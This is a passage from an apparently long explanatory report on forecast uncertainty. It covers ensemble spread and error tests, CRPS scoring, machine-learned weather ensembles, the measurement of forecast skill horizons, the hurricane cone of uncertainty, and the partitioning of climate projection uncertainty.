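The five members from earlier in this report put tomorrow's high at 73, 74, 75, 76 and 77 °F. Their variance is 2.5, so the expected squared error is 1.2 × 2.5 = 3. The typical error is therefore 1.7 °F, compared with a spread of 1.6 °F. With 50 members, the factor of 1.2 falls to 1.02, and forecasters can usually ignore it.

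The test assumes that forecasts are right on average. If they are 2 °F too warm, the bias adds 4 to the mean squared error, and the ensemble looks too narrow even if its spread is correct. Errors in the observations have a similar effect, so a careful test subtracts their variance too.

A rank histogram is another way to check the spread. For each past forecast, the forecaster sorts the members from lowest to highest and records where the outcome falls among them. With 50 members, there are 51 possible positions, including below all the members and above all of them. If the ensemble is reliable, the outcome is equally likely to fall in each position, so the histogram is flat and the outcome lies outside the ensemble about 4 percent of the time.

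A U shape means the outcome falls at the ends too often, which usually indicates too little spread. If a bell-curve forecast had half the correct spread, the outcome would fall outside the range of the 50 members about 27 percent of the time. A dome shape suggests too much spread, and a slope suggests the forecasts are consistently too high or too low.

An ensemble can pass both tests and still be unreliable. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, simulated one whose members had four times the variance of the real weather over the whole period. Whenever it predicted unusual weather, the outcome was closer to normal than most of the members. In other situations the errors went the opposite way, and they cancelled out over all the forecasts, so the spread matched the error and the rank histogram was flat.

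They found a similar pattern in Canada's operational ensemble. Over the southeastern United States in one summer, the spread of its five-day temperature forecasts looked almost perfect after they removed the average bias, but the ensemble still predicted extreme warmth too often.

A forecaster who relies on the standard tests can even choose the wrong correction. In another of Dirkson and Buehner's simulations, the forecasts exaggerated every departure from normal by a factor of two. If typical departures in the real weather have a size of 1, their formulas give this ensemble a spread of 0.63 and an error of 1.00. It also has a U-shaped rank histogram, so a forecaster would probably add more spread. Adding random noise to the members makes the spread match the error, at about 1.00. But halving each member's departure from normal is the better correction, because it reduces both the spread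 and the error to 0.32.

Dirkson and Buehner recommend checking separately whether the members have the right average over many forecasts, whether they vary as much as the real weather does, and whether they correlate as closely with the outcome as with each other.

### Scoring probabilities

Forecasters also want a single score that rewards both accuracy and the right amount of spread. The usual one is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

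CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − H(x − y))² dx

F(x) is the forecast probability that the value will be x or lower, and y is the outcome. H is 0 when x is below y and 1 otherwise, which is the forecast that someone who knew the outcome would give. The CRPS measures how far the actual forecast is from that one. Lower scores are better, and they have the same units as the quantity being forecast.

Suppose tomorrow's high is 77 °F. For the five members above, F is 0.2 between 73 and 74, 0.4 between 74 and 75, 0.6 between 75 and 76, and 0.8 between 76 and 77, and H is 0 in all four intervals. The score is 0.04 + 0.16 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.2 °F. The CRPS of a forecast without spread equals its absolute error, so a single forecast of 75 °F would score 2 °F.

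The CRPS rewards honest probabilities because it adds up squared errors over every threshold x. Suppose the true probability that the high will be below 75 °F is p, and the forecaster states q. The expected squared error at that threshold is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The forecaster cannot change the last term, and the other is smallest when q equals p, so stating anything other than the true probability makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property "proper".

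Leutbecher gives a formula for a bell-curve forecast that has the right centre but possibly the wrong spread. If σ is the true standard deviation and s is the stated one, then

expected CRPS = (√(2σ² + 2s²) − s) ÷ √π

If the true spread is 2 °F, the formula gives:

| Stated spread | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|
| 0 °F (a single forecast) | 1.60 °F |
| 1 °F | 1.22 °F |
| 2 °F | 1.13 °F |
| 4 °F | 1.31 °F |

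A forecast with the correct spread gets the best CRPS, but halving that spread makes the score only 8 percent worse. An ensemble can therefore have a good CRPS and a poor spread, which is one reason to report the spread tests as well. The logarithmic score, which depends on the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome, penalises overconfidence more heavily. Weather services still use the CRPS widely, including to decide how far ahead their forecasts are useful.

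### Telling easy days from hard ones

An ensemble's spread is informative only if it is wider on the days when errors turn out to be larger. A forecaster can get the average spread right without an ensemble by making a single forecast and attaching the usual error for that lead time, but that error estimate is the same every day.

To test this, Leutbecher sorted forecasts into 20 equal groups by spread and compared the average spread and error in each. In the winter of 2008/09, ECMWF's one-day forecasts exaggerated the differences between days, with too much spread in the high-spread groups and too little in the low-spread groups. In an earlier winter, the match between spread and error was close to ideal by day five.

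Leutbecher also used wind forecasts from 2008/09 to measure how much the variation in spread improved the ensemble. At day five, the full ensemble was as good as a fixed-spread forecast centred on the same ensemble mean but issued 4 hours later. Centring the fixed-spread forecast on the ensemble mean instead of the control gained about 17 hours. By this measure, most of the ensemble's advantage therefore came from averaging the members rather than from distinguishing easy days from hard ones. The logarithmic score showed a larger gain from the varying spread, 11 hours.

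These figures are old, and ECMWF's ensemble has improved since. *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS* (Haiden, 2026) finds that, when averaged over a large area, the spread of five-day temperature forecasts is a useful predictor of day-to-day changes in the error.

An ensemble's spread is a much weaker guide to the error of any single forecast than to the average error over many. Even in a perfectly reliable ensemble, the error for a given spread varies considerably, as *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* (2015) points out. If the errors follow a bell curve with a spread of 2 °F, about a third will be smaller than 0.9 °F and another third larger than 1.9 °F.

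### Correcting an ensemble with past forecasts

Forecasters can correct many of the remaining faults with hindcasts, which ECMWF now runs with 11 members per date. The hindcasts show how large the bias is, and whether the spread is too small, for each place, season and lead time.

A simple method subtracts the bias and then adjusts the members:

corrected member = normal + α · (ensemble mean − normal) + β · (member − ensemble mean)

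Here α changes how far the forecast departs from the seasonal normal, and β changes the spread. Suppose hindcasts show that the forecasts are 2 °F too warm, that their spread should be 1.5 times as large, and that α needs no change. Members at 73, 74, 75, 76 and 77 °F then become 70, 71.5, 73, 74.5 and 76 °F. For Dirkson and Buehner's exaggerated forecasts, α and β should both be one half.

Multiplying every spread by the same number also stretches the differences between days, which may already be too large. *Singular vector ensemble forecasting systems and the prediction of flow dependent uncertainty* describes a case where the average spread needed to increase while its variation needed to decrease. If the variation contained no information, the best correction would give every day the same spread. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) shows that statistical correction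 can make the spread as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but loses information that its variation might have carried.

All these corrections assume that future errors will resemble past ones. Weather services have good reason to assume this, because they can run today's model on two decades of past weather.

### Machine-learned ensembles

AI weather models can also produce ensembles. They learn from past weather data how much the members should differ, so their designers don't have to specify every source of error.

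GenCast, a diffusion model that Google DeepMind introduced in December 2024, starts from random noise and refines it step by step into a plausible state of the atmosphere 12 hours later. It then repeats the process from that state. Different noise produces different ensemble members. GenCast's skill is comparable to that of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

Google's later system, WeatherNext 2, uses a method called FGN, which makes ensemble members by varying the neural network itself in ways learned during training (Alet, Price and colleagues, 2025, *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals*). The training minimises the CRPS at each location, so the network could in principle give good probabilities for Paris and for Lyon but unrealistic combinations of the two. Alet and colleagues report that FGN nonetheless learned realistic spatial patterns and significantly outperformed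 the best earlier models.

ECMWF put its machine-learned ensemble, AIFS ENS, into operation on 1 July 2025. It has 51 members and a grid of 31 km, much coarser than the physics-based ensemble's 9 km. ECMWF's *Machine Learning Process for AIFS ENS* says that 50 members start from states perturbed in the same way as the physics-based ensemble's. The network itself is probabilistic, so even the control forecast is not truly unperturbed. One forecast takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor, which makes much larger ensembles practical.

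Its training also uses a version of the CRPS, for which lower is better. For an ensemble, the score equals the average distance between the members and the outcome, minus half the average distance between pairs of members. If the network makes all its members identical, the second term is zero and nothing is subtracted, but scattering them too widely increases the first term by more than it increases the amount subtracted.

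When an ensemble has few members, the ordinary CRPS subtracts too little for spread, because it counts each member's zero distance from itself when averaging the distances between members. In the five-member example, leaving out those zeros lowers the score from 1.2 to 1.0 °F. In *AIFS-CRPS*, Lang, Alexe and colleagues (2024) train the network on an "almost fair" score that removes most of this bias.

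In ECMWF's evaluations, AIFS ENS forecasts most variables better than the physics-based ensemble, with errors typically 5 to 15 percent lower several days ahead (Haiden and Chevallier, *Forecast performance 2025*). For rain, it gains half a day to a day of lead time. Haiden finds that the spread of AIFS ENS also matches its error more closely for five-day temperature forecasts. In winter it makes 10 to 20 percent fewer large temperature errors outside the tropics, although in Europe it is not always better.

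There are exceptions. AIFS forecasts place tropical cyclones more accurately but tend to make them too weak. ECMWF's *AIFS ENS becomes operational* reports worse temperature forecasts about 16 km above the ground. Some of the advantage comes from smaller biases, and statistical correction can remove the biases of a physics-based forecast. Lang and colleagues found that their model's forecasts several weeks ahead beat those of the physics-based ensemble before such a correction, but were only competitive with them afterwards.

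The physics-based ensemble is also improving. The November 2024 upgrade, which introduced the new random changes to the model's physics, improved its scores for the upper atmosphere more than any other upgrade since 2011. But Haiden and Chevallier note that the spread in the ensemble's forecasts of tropical cyclone positions went from too small to too large. ECMWF's May 2026 upgrade then reduced the spread in wind speeds near the surface.

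Most published results for AIFS ENS concern its first version. On 12 May 2026, ECMWF replaced that version with a second, whose training score compares forecasts and outcomes at several spatial scales instead of only point by point (ECMWF, 2026). ECMWF had to make the change on the same day as an upgrade to its physics-based system, because the old network's forecasts became worse when they started from the new system's analyses.

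Chen and colleagues question whether small errors grow realistically in machine-learned ensembles. A spread that matches the forecast error does not settle this question, because AIFS ENS can learn from decades of data how wide its spread should be at day five without reproducing the error growth that makes the day-five forecast uncertain.

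## How do weather services measure and report how far ahead they can see?

Weather services usually score many past forecasts and report the lead time at which the average score crosses a chosen threshold. For ECMWF's forecasts of the large-scale flow over the northern hemisphere, that lead time ranges from eight days to more than four weeks, depending on the score and threshold.

### Measuring a skill horizon

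Buizza and Leutbecher (2015), in *The Forecast Skill Horizon*, wanted one way to score forecasts of every kind of weather. Earlier researchers had scored forecasts of local weather, monthly averages and tropical rain patterns in different ways, which made the results hard to compare.

The study used 107 forecasts that ECMWF started on Mondays and Thursdays between 2 July 2012 and 8 July 2013. Each had 51 members and ran for 32 days. The study corrected each forecast for bias using 500 hindcasts from the same time of year, with five members for each of five starting dates in each of the previous 20 years.

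The reference forecast was also an ensemble, with 100 members. Each member was a real 32-day stretch of past weather that began on one of the same five dates in one of the same 20 years. For a forecast that started on 15 November 2012, one member was the weather that followed 8 November 1992. This ensemble has the right range of weather for the season but contains no information about the current state of the atmosphere.

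They then compared the CRPS of the two ensembles, averaged over a large area and the whole year. The forecast starts with a much lower (better) score, and the gap narrows as lead time increases. The skill horizon is the lead time at which the gap stops being statistically significant at the 99 percent level. In days, they found:

| Quantity | Northern hemisphere | Tropics | Southern hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
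| Height of the 500 hPa surface (about 5.5 km up) | 22 | not given | 19 |
| Temperature, about 1.5 km up | 23 | 22 | 16.5 |
| West–east wind, about 1.5 km up | 17 | 21.5 | 15.5 |
| Temperature, about 12 km up | 28 | 19.5 | 19 |
| West–east wind, about 12 km up | 23.5 | 25.5 | 21 |

The paper's summary gives a range of 16 to 23 days, which leaves out the longest horizons in the upper atmosphere. One of the paper's tables gives 21 days instead of 22 for the 500 hPa height in the north, so one-day differences mean little.

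All these figures are for a single moment and for fields with detail down to about 170 km. Averages have longer horizons, such as 26 days for eight-day averages of the 500 hPa height in the north. If the forecast also keeps only features larger than about 3,000 km, it still beats the reference at day 28, the last day Buizza and Leutbecher could check. Across all variables and areas, each extra day of averaging adds about half a day to the horizon.

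Part of that gain is an artefact, because an eight-day average centred on day 20 includes day 16, which is easier to predict. Buizza and Leutbecher compared the score for the forecast of the average with the average of the daily scores over the same eight days, and the forecast of the average still did better. Averaging removes some of the unpredictable detail and keeps the slower changes that the model can predict.

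Those slower changes also explain how a forecast can have skill after two weeks, when errors in the details of the weather have grown about as large as they can. The ocean, sea ice and soil change more slowly than the air and continue to influence which kinds of weather are likely. An ensemble can detect a small shift in those odds that a single forecast would miss.

### How the method changes the answer

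A forecast's horizon can depend heavily on whether its bias is corrected. Without the correction, the horizon falls from 22 days to 19 for the 500 hPa height in the north, and from 22 days to 12.5 for temperature in the tropics. It falls even more for eight-day averages of tropical temperature, from more than 28 days to 6.5, because averaging cancels random errors but leaves the bias, which then makes up more of the remaining error.

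The measured horizon also depends on the number of forecasts tested. Buizza and Leutbecher repeated the calculation with only 28 forecasts spread over the year, and the horizon for the 500 hPa height in the north was 18.5 days. The forecasts were no worse, but with about a quarter as many cases, the margin of error roughly doubles, so the gap between the two scores has to be about twice as large to count as significant. They note that a larger sample might have lengthened all their horizons. For a field with only a handful of past forecasts, this test would give a short horizon even if the forecasts were good.

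The choice of reference forecast can also change the horizon. Buizza and Leutbecher point out that, because the climate is warming, a model that predicts the warming correctly might beat an ensemble of weather from the past 20 years at very long lead times, even if it predicts nothing about the weather of a particular week.

A forecast horizon therefore needs to be reported with at least four details: the variable, the scale in space and time, the reference forecast and the threshold. For example, the statement "Weather forecasts have skill for 22 days" leaves out all four.

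### The older convention

Long before this work, forecasters judged their models by the anomaly correlation. An anomaly is the difference between a value and the normal for that place and date. If f is the forecast anomaly at a grid point and a is the anomaly that occurred there, then

anomaly correlation = Σ(f · a) ÷ √(Σf² · Σa²)

where Σ means a sum over all the grid points, usually weighted by area. Suppose a model forecasts anomalies of +4, +2 and −2 °F at three places, and the outcomes are +2, +4 and −4 °F. The correlation is 24 ÷ √(24 × 36), or 0.82. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast whose pattern has nothing to do with the outcome scores about 0.

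Forecasters conventionally consider a forecast useful until its anomaly correlation falls below 0.6, a threshold they chose from experience. According to ECMWF's user guide, the forecast positions of features such as high- and low-pressure systems are no longer considered to have value below that level. In the year to June 2024, the anomaly correlation of ECMWF's control forecast typically fell to 0.6 around day 8 or 9, and that of its ensemble mean around day 10.

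The threshold has a simple relation to climatology. Let F be the typical size of the forecast anomalies, A the typical size of the real ones, and r the anomaly correlation. If the forecast has no overall bias, then

mean squared error = F² + A² − 2rFA

Someone who always forecasts the normal has F = 0 and a mean squared error of A². A realistic model produces anomalies as large as the real ones, so F = A and its mean squared error is 2A²(1 − r). It does better than the normal only while r is above 0.5. An ideal ensemble mean behaves differently, because its members disagree more as lead time grows and their average moves towards the normal. Its anomalies shrink to F = rA, which makes its mean squared error A²(1 − r²). As a fraction of the typical error from forecasting the normal, the errors are:

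| Anomaly correlation | Single forecast | Ideal ensemble mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 0 | 1.41 | 1.00 |

A single forecast at the 0.6 threshold is thus only about 11 percent more accurate than the seasonal normal, and it soon becomes less accurate than the normal. An ideal ensemble mean never does, which is one reason horizons based on ensembles are so much longer.

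The correlation does not change if every forecast anomaly doubles, so a model that predicts heatwaves in the right places but at twice their actual intensity still gets a perfect score. Forecasters therefore also check the size of the errors.

The two conventions give these horizons for ECMWF's forecasts of the 500 hPa height in the northern hemisphere:

| Test | Horizon |
|---|---|
| Control forecast reaches a correlation of 0.6 (2023–24) | 8–9 days |
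| Ensemble mean reaches a correlation of 0.6 (2023–24) | about 10 days |
| Control forecast no longer beats a random stretch of past weather (2012–13) | 17 days |
| Ensemble no longer beats 100 stretches of past weather (2012–13) | 22 days |
| The same, for eight-day averages of features over about 3,000 km | more than 28 days |

The first two rows describe a newer and better system than the others but have the shortest horizons. A reader who compared the "8-day" horizon from 2024 with the "22-day" horizon from 2013 would wrongly conclude that forecasts had become much worse.

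### The horizons that services publish

The numbers weather services publish most regularly use thresholds of this kind. NOAA's *GEFS Anomaly Correlation Coefficient (2017–2024)* plots the lead time at which the US ensemble's correlation falls to 0.8 and to 0.6 for each month, along with a 13-month average. NOAA's *Global Model Verification (Medium-Range Weather)* lists a chart of the "useful forecast day" that goes back to 1989.

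ECMWF tracks its progress with eight headline scores, four of which are lead times. One of the two main scores is the lead time at which the single forecast's anomaly correlation for 500 hPa height falls to 0.8. The other is the lead time at which the ensemble's continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) for temperature about 1.5 km up is only 25 percent better than the reference's.

ECMWF chose these thresholds so that each score would measure skill at the lead times it wanted to monitor, not on the basis of what users can tolerate. For rain, Haiden, Janousek and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* that a threshold of 45 percent makes one score measure skill at three to four days, and a threshold of 10 percent makes another measure it at about seven. Using the second score to conclude that rain forecasts are good for seven days would therefore be circular. The scores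 can still show change, because the thresholds stay the same from year to year.

Three of the other headline scores measure performance at a fixed lead time. One is the share of five-day temperature forecasts with a large error, which ECMWF defines as a CRPS above 5 °C. According to Haiden and colleagues, that share has fallen from about 7 percent to 3 percent in 20 years. Readers can understand this measure without knowing what an anomaly correlation is.

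### How the range has grown

Forecasts have improved by roughly a day per decade. Leading global models gained about a day in the northern hemisphere during the 1990s. In a 2017 seminar, Buizza, Leutbecher and Janousek gave ECMWF's gains over the previous ten years, each measured at a fixed threshold:

| Forecast | Gain, 2007–2017 |
|---|---|
| 500 hPa height, single forecast | 0.8 days |
| Temperature about 1.5 km up, ensemble | 1.5 days |
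| Rain, single forecast | 0.9 days |
| Rain, ensemble | 1.7 days |

The ensemble gained nearly twice as much as the single forecast. Forecasts of some slower phenomena gained more. One such phenomenon is the Madden–Julian oscillation, a large area of cloud and rain that moves eastward through the tropics over one to two months. Buizza and Leutbecher report that ECMWF could predict it about 27 days ahead by 2013, having gained about a day per year since 2004.

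The seminar also examined where the improvement came from, by fitting an equation to the growth of the forecast error E:

rate of growth = (a · E + S) · (1 − E ÷ E_sat)

Here a is the rate at which existing errors amplify, S is the error that the imperfect model adds as it runs, and E_sat is again the saturation error. Between the early 2000s and the mid-2010s, the initial error fell from 1.2 to 0.55 and S fell from 2.7 to 1.3, so both more than halved. But a rose from 0.33 to 0.37 per day, which shortened the doubling time of small errors from 2.1 days to 1.9. Faster growth would be expected if the remaining errors are in smaller and faster motions, and it cancels some of the benefit of better starting states.

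The speakers then extrapolated all three trends to 2030, much as AI forecasters extrapolate theirs. The speakers expected the horizon to lengthen by another 0.6 to 1.4 days over the next decade if the improvements continued.

Haiden and colleagues report that ECMWF's main score for the single forecast stayed high in the year to mid-2025 but showed no clear sign of improvement. They attribute this to natural year-to-year variation, which hides small gains, and to the single forecast having improved less than the ensemble. But the error of the six-day forecast was the lowest yet in both hemispheres, and the average error in three-day forecasts of tropical cyclone positions also fell to a record low, slightly under 150 km.

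Some of those records may be partly due to weather that was easier to predict. To check this, ECMWF also scores forecasts from ERA5, a system it does not upgrade but whose scores also improve when the weather is easier to predict. By this test, the ensemble's five-day forecasts really were the best so far, while the cyclone record was partly due to easier storms.

AI models have extended the forecast range slightly. Haiden and colleagues estimate that these models lead ECMWF's physics-based single forecast by about a third of a day for the large-scale flow and about half a day for tropical cyclone positions. They also find that the lead tends to shrink unless developers retrain the models on recent data.

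Skill can also appear to grow because the reference forecast gets worse. ECMWF compares its forecasts for weeks three and four with persistence, which here means assuming that the conditions forecast for week two will continue. In recent winters the forecasts beat persistence by a wide margin for the first time. But Haiden and colleagues find persistence did unusually badly in those winters, apparently because long-lasting "blocked" weather patterns were rare. Haiden and Chevallier describe the upward trend for weeks three and four as only marginally significant.

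### Windows of opportunity

Forecast horizons vary widely from week to week, which a yearly average doesn't show. Forecasters call the periods when they can predict unusually far ahead "windows of opportunity".

In an example from the 2017 seminar, ECMWF researchers tested forecasts of the probability that temperatures in Europe would be in the warmest third for the season, 19 to 25 days ahead. When the Madden–Julian oscillation was active at the start of the forecast, the forecasts were only slightly better than climatology, with a skill of 0.03 relative to it. When the oscillation was not active, they were worse than climatology, with a skill of −0.09. These results come from only 45 forecasts.

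Berner, Jaye and colleagues (2026), in *On the state-dependent predictability horizon in dynamical and AI forecasts*, looked for such windows more systematically. They sorted a climate model's hindcasts of near-surface temperature by the state of the tropical Pacific, the phase of the Madden–Julian oscillation, two large pressure patterns and soil conditions. In some regions, skill several weeks ahead was significantly higher during El Niño, La Niña and certain phases of the oscillation. In those states, unusual tropical rainfall can set off large waves in the winter jet stream that affect weather in distant regions. They conclude that averages over large areas can understate how far ahead a particular region's weather can be forecast.

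Haiden and colleagues found that ECMWF's seasonal forecast for the winter of 2024–25 had little skill in predicting the large-scale temperature pattern. They did not find this surprising, because the tropical Pacific was close to normal. The forecast for the following summer did relatively well in the northern hemisphere.

Buizza and Leutbecher explain that it is difficult for a weather service to publish a separate horizon for each state of the atmosphere, because dividing the forecasts into groups leaves fewer in each, which makes each horizon less certain. The spread of a reliable ensemble changes with every forecast, so it gives some of the same information without dividing the record. For long lead times, ECMWF's *Using Verification Metrics alongside the Forecast* advises users to check a forecast's past skill before reading much into it.

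### The hurricane cone

Many Americans have seen the "cone of uncertainty", which the US National Hurricane Center publishes for every tropical storm it tracks. The cone shows where the centre of the storm will probably go over the next five days.

The National Hurricane Center bases its forecast cone on its past errors. Under the rule for the 2025 season, forecasters place a circle around the storm's predicted position at 12 hours, 24 hours and so on, up to 120 hours. The radius of each circle is the distance that contained two-thirds of the Center's forecast errors at that lead time over the previous five years. The cone is the area the circles sweep out along the track. In recent Atlantic seasons, the radius has been about 75 km for one day ahead and about 400 km for five.

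This method measures the whole forecasting process, including the forecasters' judgement, and needs no assumptions about why errors occur. But the circles are the same size for every storm in the same ocean basin that season, whether or not the models agree about its path. ECMWF's map of strike probabilities uses an ensemble to give the chance that a cyclone will pass within 120 km of each place in the next ten days, so it can show that one storm is harder to predict than another.

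The storm's centre moves outside the cone about a third of the time, and dangerous wind, rain and flooding can extend far beyond the cone even when the forecast track is perfect.

Many people misread the hurricane forecast cone. In *Misinterpretations of the "Cone of Uncertainty" in Florida during the 2004 Hurricane Season* (2007), Broad, Leiserowitz and colleagues reported that some people paid attention only to the line down the middle, while others assumed that anywhere outside the cone was safe. When Hurricane Charley approached Florida in 2004, the line pointed towards Tampa, but the storm turned and came ashore near Punta Gorda, about 130 km to the south. Many residents were caught by surprise, although the town had been inside the cone.

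*Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data* (Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr, 2017) describes experiments that found a different mistake. People who saw a cone tended to think that the storm itself would grow as the cone widened. Those who saw an ensemble of possible tracks were less likely to think this, but they wrongly expected more damage at a place exactly on one of the lines than at a place just beside it, although the lines were only a sample of the possible tracks.

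## How do climate scientists forecast when the baseline itself is shifting?

Climate scientists forecast the statistics of future weather, such as the average temperature of a decade, and make each forecast conditional on an assumed path of greenhouse gas emissions. This avoids the two-week limit, but past averages make a poor reference forecast because the climate is changing. Each forecast also takes decades to check, so climate scientists can't score hundreds of them a year the way weather services can.

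### Two kinds of predictability

Lorenz distinguished two kinds of climate prediction in 1975. The first starts from the present state and describes what will follow and when, such as whether next winter will be colder than normal. The second describes how the statistics of the weather would differ under changed conditions. Lorenz's example was a doubling of carbon dioxide. Climate scientists call an outside influence like this a forcing and measure it in watts per square metre.

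Lorenz's rule for the number M, in which errors double at every step, shows how the second kind can succeed where the first fails. No forecast of M itself lasts long, but over a long run M spends equal time in every part of the range from 0 to 1, from almost any start, so its average is 0.50. Suppose an outside change now alters half of the rule:

next M = 2M, if M is below ½

next M = 1 − M, if M is above ½

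Every value above ½ now leads to one below ½, while values below ½ lead to either half equally often. M therefore spends two-thirds of its time below ½, and its average falls to 0.42. Errors still double whenever M is below ½, so nobody can predict M's value at step 100. Anyone who knows the new rule can predict the lower average, and knowing the starting value would not help.

A forecaster who cannot say whether it will rain in Chicago on 10 July next year can still say that July will be warmer than January, because Chicago gets more sunlight in July. Statements about the climate in 2100 similarly rely on greenhouse gases changing the Earth's heat balance.

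A forecast for a real century depends on both the present state of the climate and forcings such as carbon dioxide. Lorenz thought people would want to know how the next century would differ from the current one, natural changes included, but might have to settle for the effect of carbon dioxide alone. Slowly changing parts of the climate, such as ocean temperatures, allow some prediction from the present state. Lorenz suggested that annual averages might be predictable two years ahead but not ten, and ten-year averages 20 years ahead but not 100. These slow changes also make the effect of a forcing harder to calculate, because a model has to run long enough to average them out.

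### Three sources of uncertainty

*The Potential to Narrow Uncertainty in Regional Climate Predictions* (Hawkins and Sutton, 2009) divides the uncertainty in temperature projections into three parts. Internal variability is the natural fluctuation that would occur without forcing. Model uncertainty is the difference between models' responses to the same forcing. Scenario uncertainty comes from not knowing future emissions.

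They used 15 climate models, each run once under a high, a medium and a low emissions scenario. To each of the 45 runs they fitted a smooth curve (a fourth-order polynomial) from 1950 to 2099. They treated the curve as the response to forcing and the leftover wiggles as natural fluctuations. Then they calculated three variances:

internal variability V = variance of the wiggles, averaged over the models

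model uncertainty M(t) = variance of the curves across models, averaged over the scenarios

scenario uncertainty S(t) = variance across scenarios of the all-model average

The total is V + M(t) + S(t), and each term's share is that term divided by the total. V stays the same at every lead time, while M(t) and S(t) grow.

A made-up case with two models and two scenarios shows what this does to the shares:

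| | Early decade | Late in the century |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, low and high emissions | +0.2 and +0.2 °C | +1 and +2 °C |
| Model B, low and high emissions | +0.3 and +0.3 °C | +2 and +4 °C |
| Internal variability | 0.01 (80%) | 0.01 (1%) |
| Model uncertainty | 0.0025 (20%) | 0.625 (52%) |
| Scenario uncertainty | 0 (0%) | 0.5625 (47%) |

Hawkins and Sutton found that in the first decade of a regional temperature forecast, internal variability accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the uncertainty in most places. By the fourth decade, model uncertainty is the largest part almost everywhere. By the ninth, scenario uncertainty is the largest over much of the globe, though model uncertainty is still larger at high latitudes. Scenarios contribute very little for about the first 30 years, so a planner who needs temperatures for the next two decades can mostly ignore disagreements about future emissions.

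Total uncertainty grows with lead time, but for a while the expected warming grows faster. As a fraction of the warming since 2000, the uncertainty in global temperature is smallest about 40 years ahead. For the British Isles, with warming measured from the 1971–2000 average, it is smallest about 65 years ahead. Before the minimum, natural fluctuations obscure the warming, and afterwards the emissions scenarios diverge. A weather forecast only gets worse with lead time, but a climate forecast can be too uncertain at first, good enough for some decades and then too uncertain again if the user sets a tolerance as a percentage of the expected change.

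Hawkins and Sutton warned that their method measures how much climate projections differ from each other, and that very little research had examined how this spread relates to the projections' actual errors.

### What large ensembles changed

Hawkins and Sutton had only one run per model, so they had to assume that a smooth curve could separate the forced response from natural fluctuations. A natural swing that lasts several decades can bend that curve, and the method then counts the swing as disagreement between models.

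Lehner, Deser and colleagues (2020), in *Partitioning climate projection uncertainty with multiple large ensembles and CMIP5/6*, avoided the curve by using seven climate models, each run 16 to 100 times by its modelling centre. A model's runs use the same equations and forcing and differ only in their starting states. The average of the runs estimates the forced response, and the differences between the runs show the natural variability.

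They also used these runs to test the older method. They took many runs of a single model, treated each as if it came from a different model, and fitted the curves, so model uncertainty should have been zero. For global temperature, the method assigned it about 10 percent of total uncertainty around 2020, falling below 5 percent by 2040. For the British Isles, the maximum error was between 10 and 50 percent, depending on the model. The 2009 partition is therefore reliable for the whole globe but much less so for a small region.

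Lehner and colleagues then applied the partition to two generations of models, which the field calls CMIP5 and CMIP6 after the projects that coordinated the runs. These are the average shares for local temperature, with internal variability as the remainder:

| | 2015–24 | 2045–54 | 2085–94 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMIP5: internal variability | 55% | 9% | 2% |
| CMIP5: model uncertainty | 14% | 26% | 24% |
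| CMIP5: scenario uncertainty | 31% | 65% | 74% |
| CMIP6: internal variability | 58% | 9% | 1% |
| CMIP6: model uncertainty | 40% | 65% | 45% |
| CMIP6: scenario uncertainty | 2% | 26% | 54% |

The shares of uncertainty due to models and to scenarios differ greatly between CMIP5 and CMIP6. One reason is that the CMIP5 scenarios separate after 2005 and the CMIP6 scenarios after 2014, so the older ones have had nearly a decade longer to diverge. The other is that the CMIP6 models vary more in how strongly the climate responds. The shares therefore depend on which models are used and when their scenarios start, as well as on the climate.

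Models also differ in the size of the natural fluctuations, or internal variability, they simulate. Early in the century, internal variability's share of the uncertainty in global temperature can change by almost 50 percentage points depending on the model used to estimate it. For winter rain and snow near Seattle, internal variability still accounts for over 70 percent of the uncertainty at the end of the century, so better models would narrow that forecast very little. Deser, Lehner and colleagues describe such limits as irreducible, especially for single regions and decades, in *Insights from earth system model initial-condition large ensembles and future prospects*.

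### Why the spread of climate models is not a probability

Climate scientists call their collection of models an "ensemble of opportunity" because it contains whichever models the world's modelling centres chose to build and submit. Nobody chose them to be a fair sample of the ways the climate might behave, so if 21 of 28 models project more than 3 °C of warming, that does not mean the chance of more than 3 °C is 75 percent.

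Many of these models also share code and assumptions, so they tend to share errors. If the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ, the average of N models is only as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) · ρ)

With 28 models and a correlation (ρ) of 0.3, the effective number of independent models is about three. Adding more models of the same kind cannot raise it above 1/ρ, or about 3.3.

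Disagreement between models cannot reveal an error that all of them share. In 1975, Lorenz gave the example of some simple models that used the Earth's temperature to calculate how much sunlight it reflects. Their formula fitted modern measurements, but those all came from a warm period between ice ages, so it might fail in an ice age. Models can also leave out the same process. Hawkins and Sutton note that the models they used neglected carbon-cycle feedbacks, and that their estimates of all three uncertainties are probably too low. The working paper *Probabilistic regional and seasonal predictions of twenty-first century temperature and precipitation* similarly criticizes published regional probabilities for covering too few of the ways a model could be wrong.

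In CMIP6 the spread was misleading in the other direction as well. Some of the new models respond to greenhouse gases more strongly than any in CMIP5, and several studies concluded that CMIP6 models overestimate the response. To correct for this, Lehner and colleagues gave each model a weight based on its warming from 1981 to 2014:

weight = 1 ÷ (observed trend + |model's trend − observed trend|)

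A model that warmed twice as fast as the real world gets half the weight of one that matched the observed warming exactly. Recent warming is a reasonable guide to future warming because the cooling effect of air pollution stayed roughly constant worldwide over that period, so greenhouse gases were the main cause. In CMIP6, the correlation between a model's recent warming and its warming over the whole century is 0.79. The weights brought the projections from the two generations of models closer together, though Lehner and colleagues say it remains unclear how strongly to penalise a poor match.

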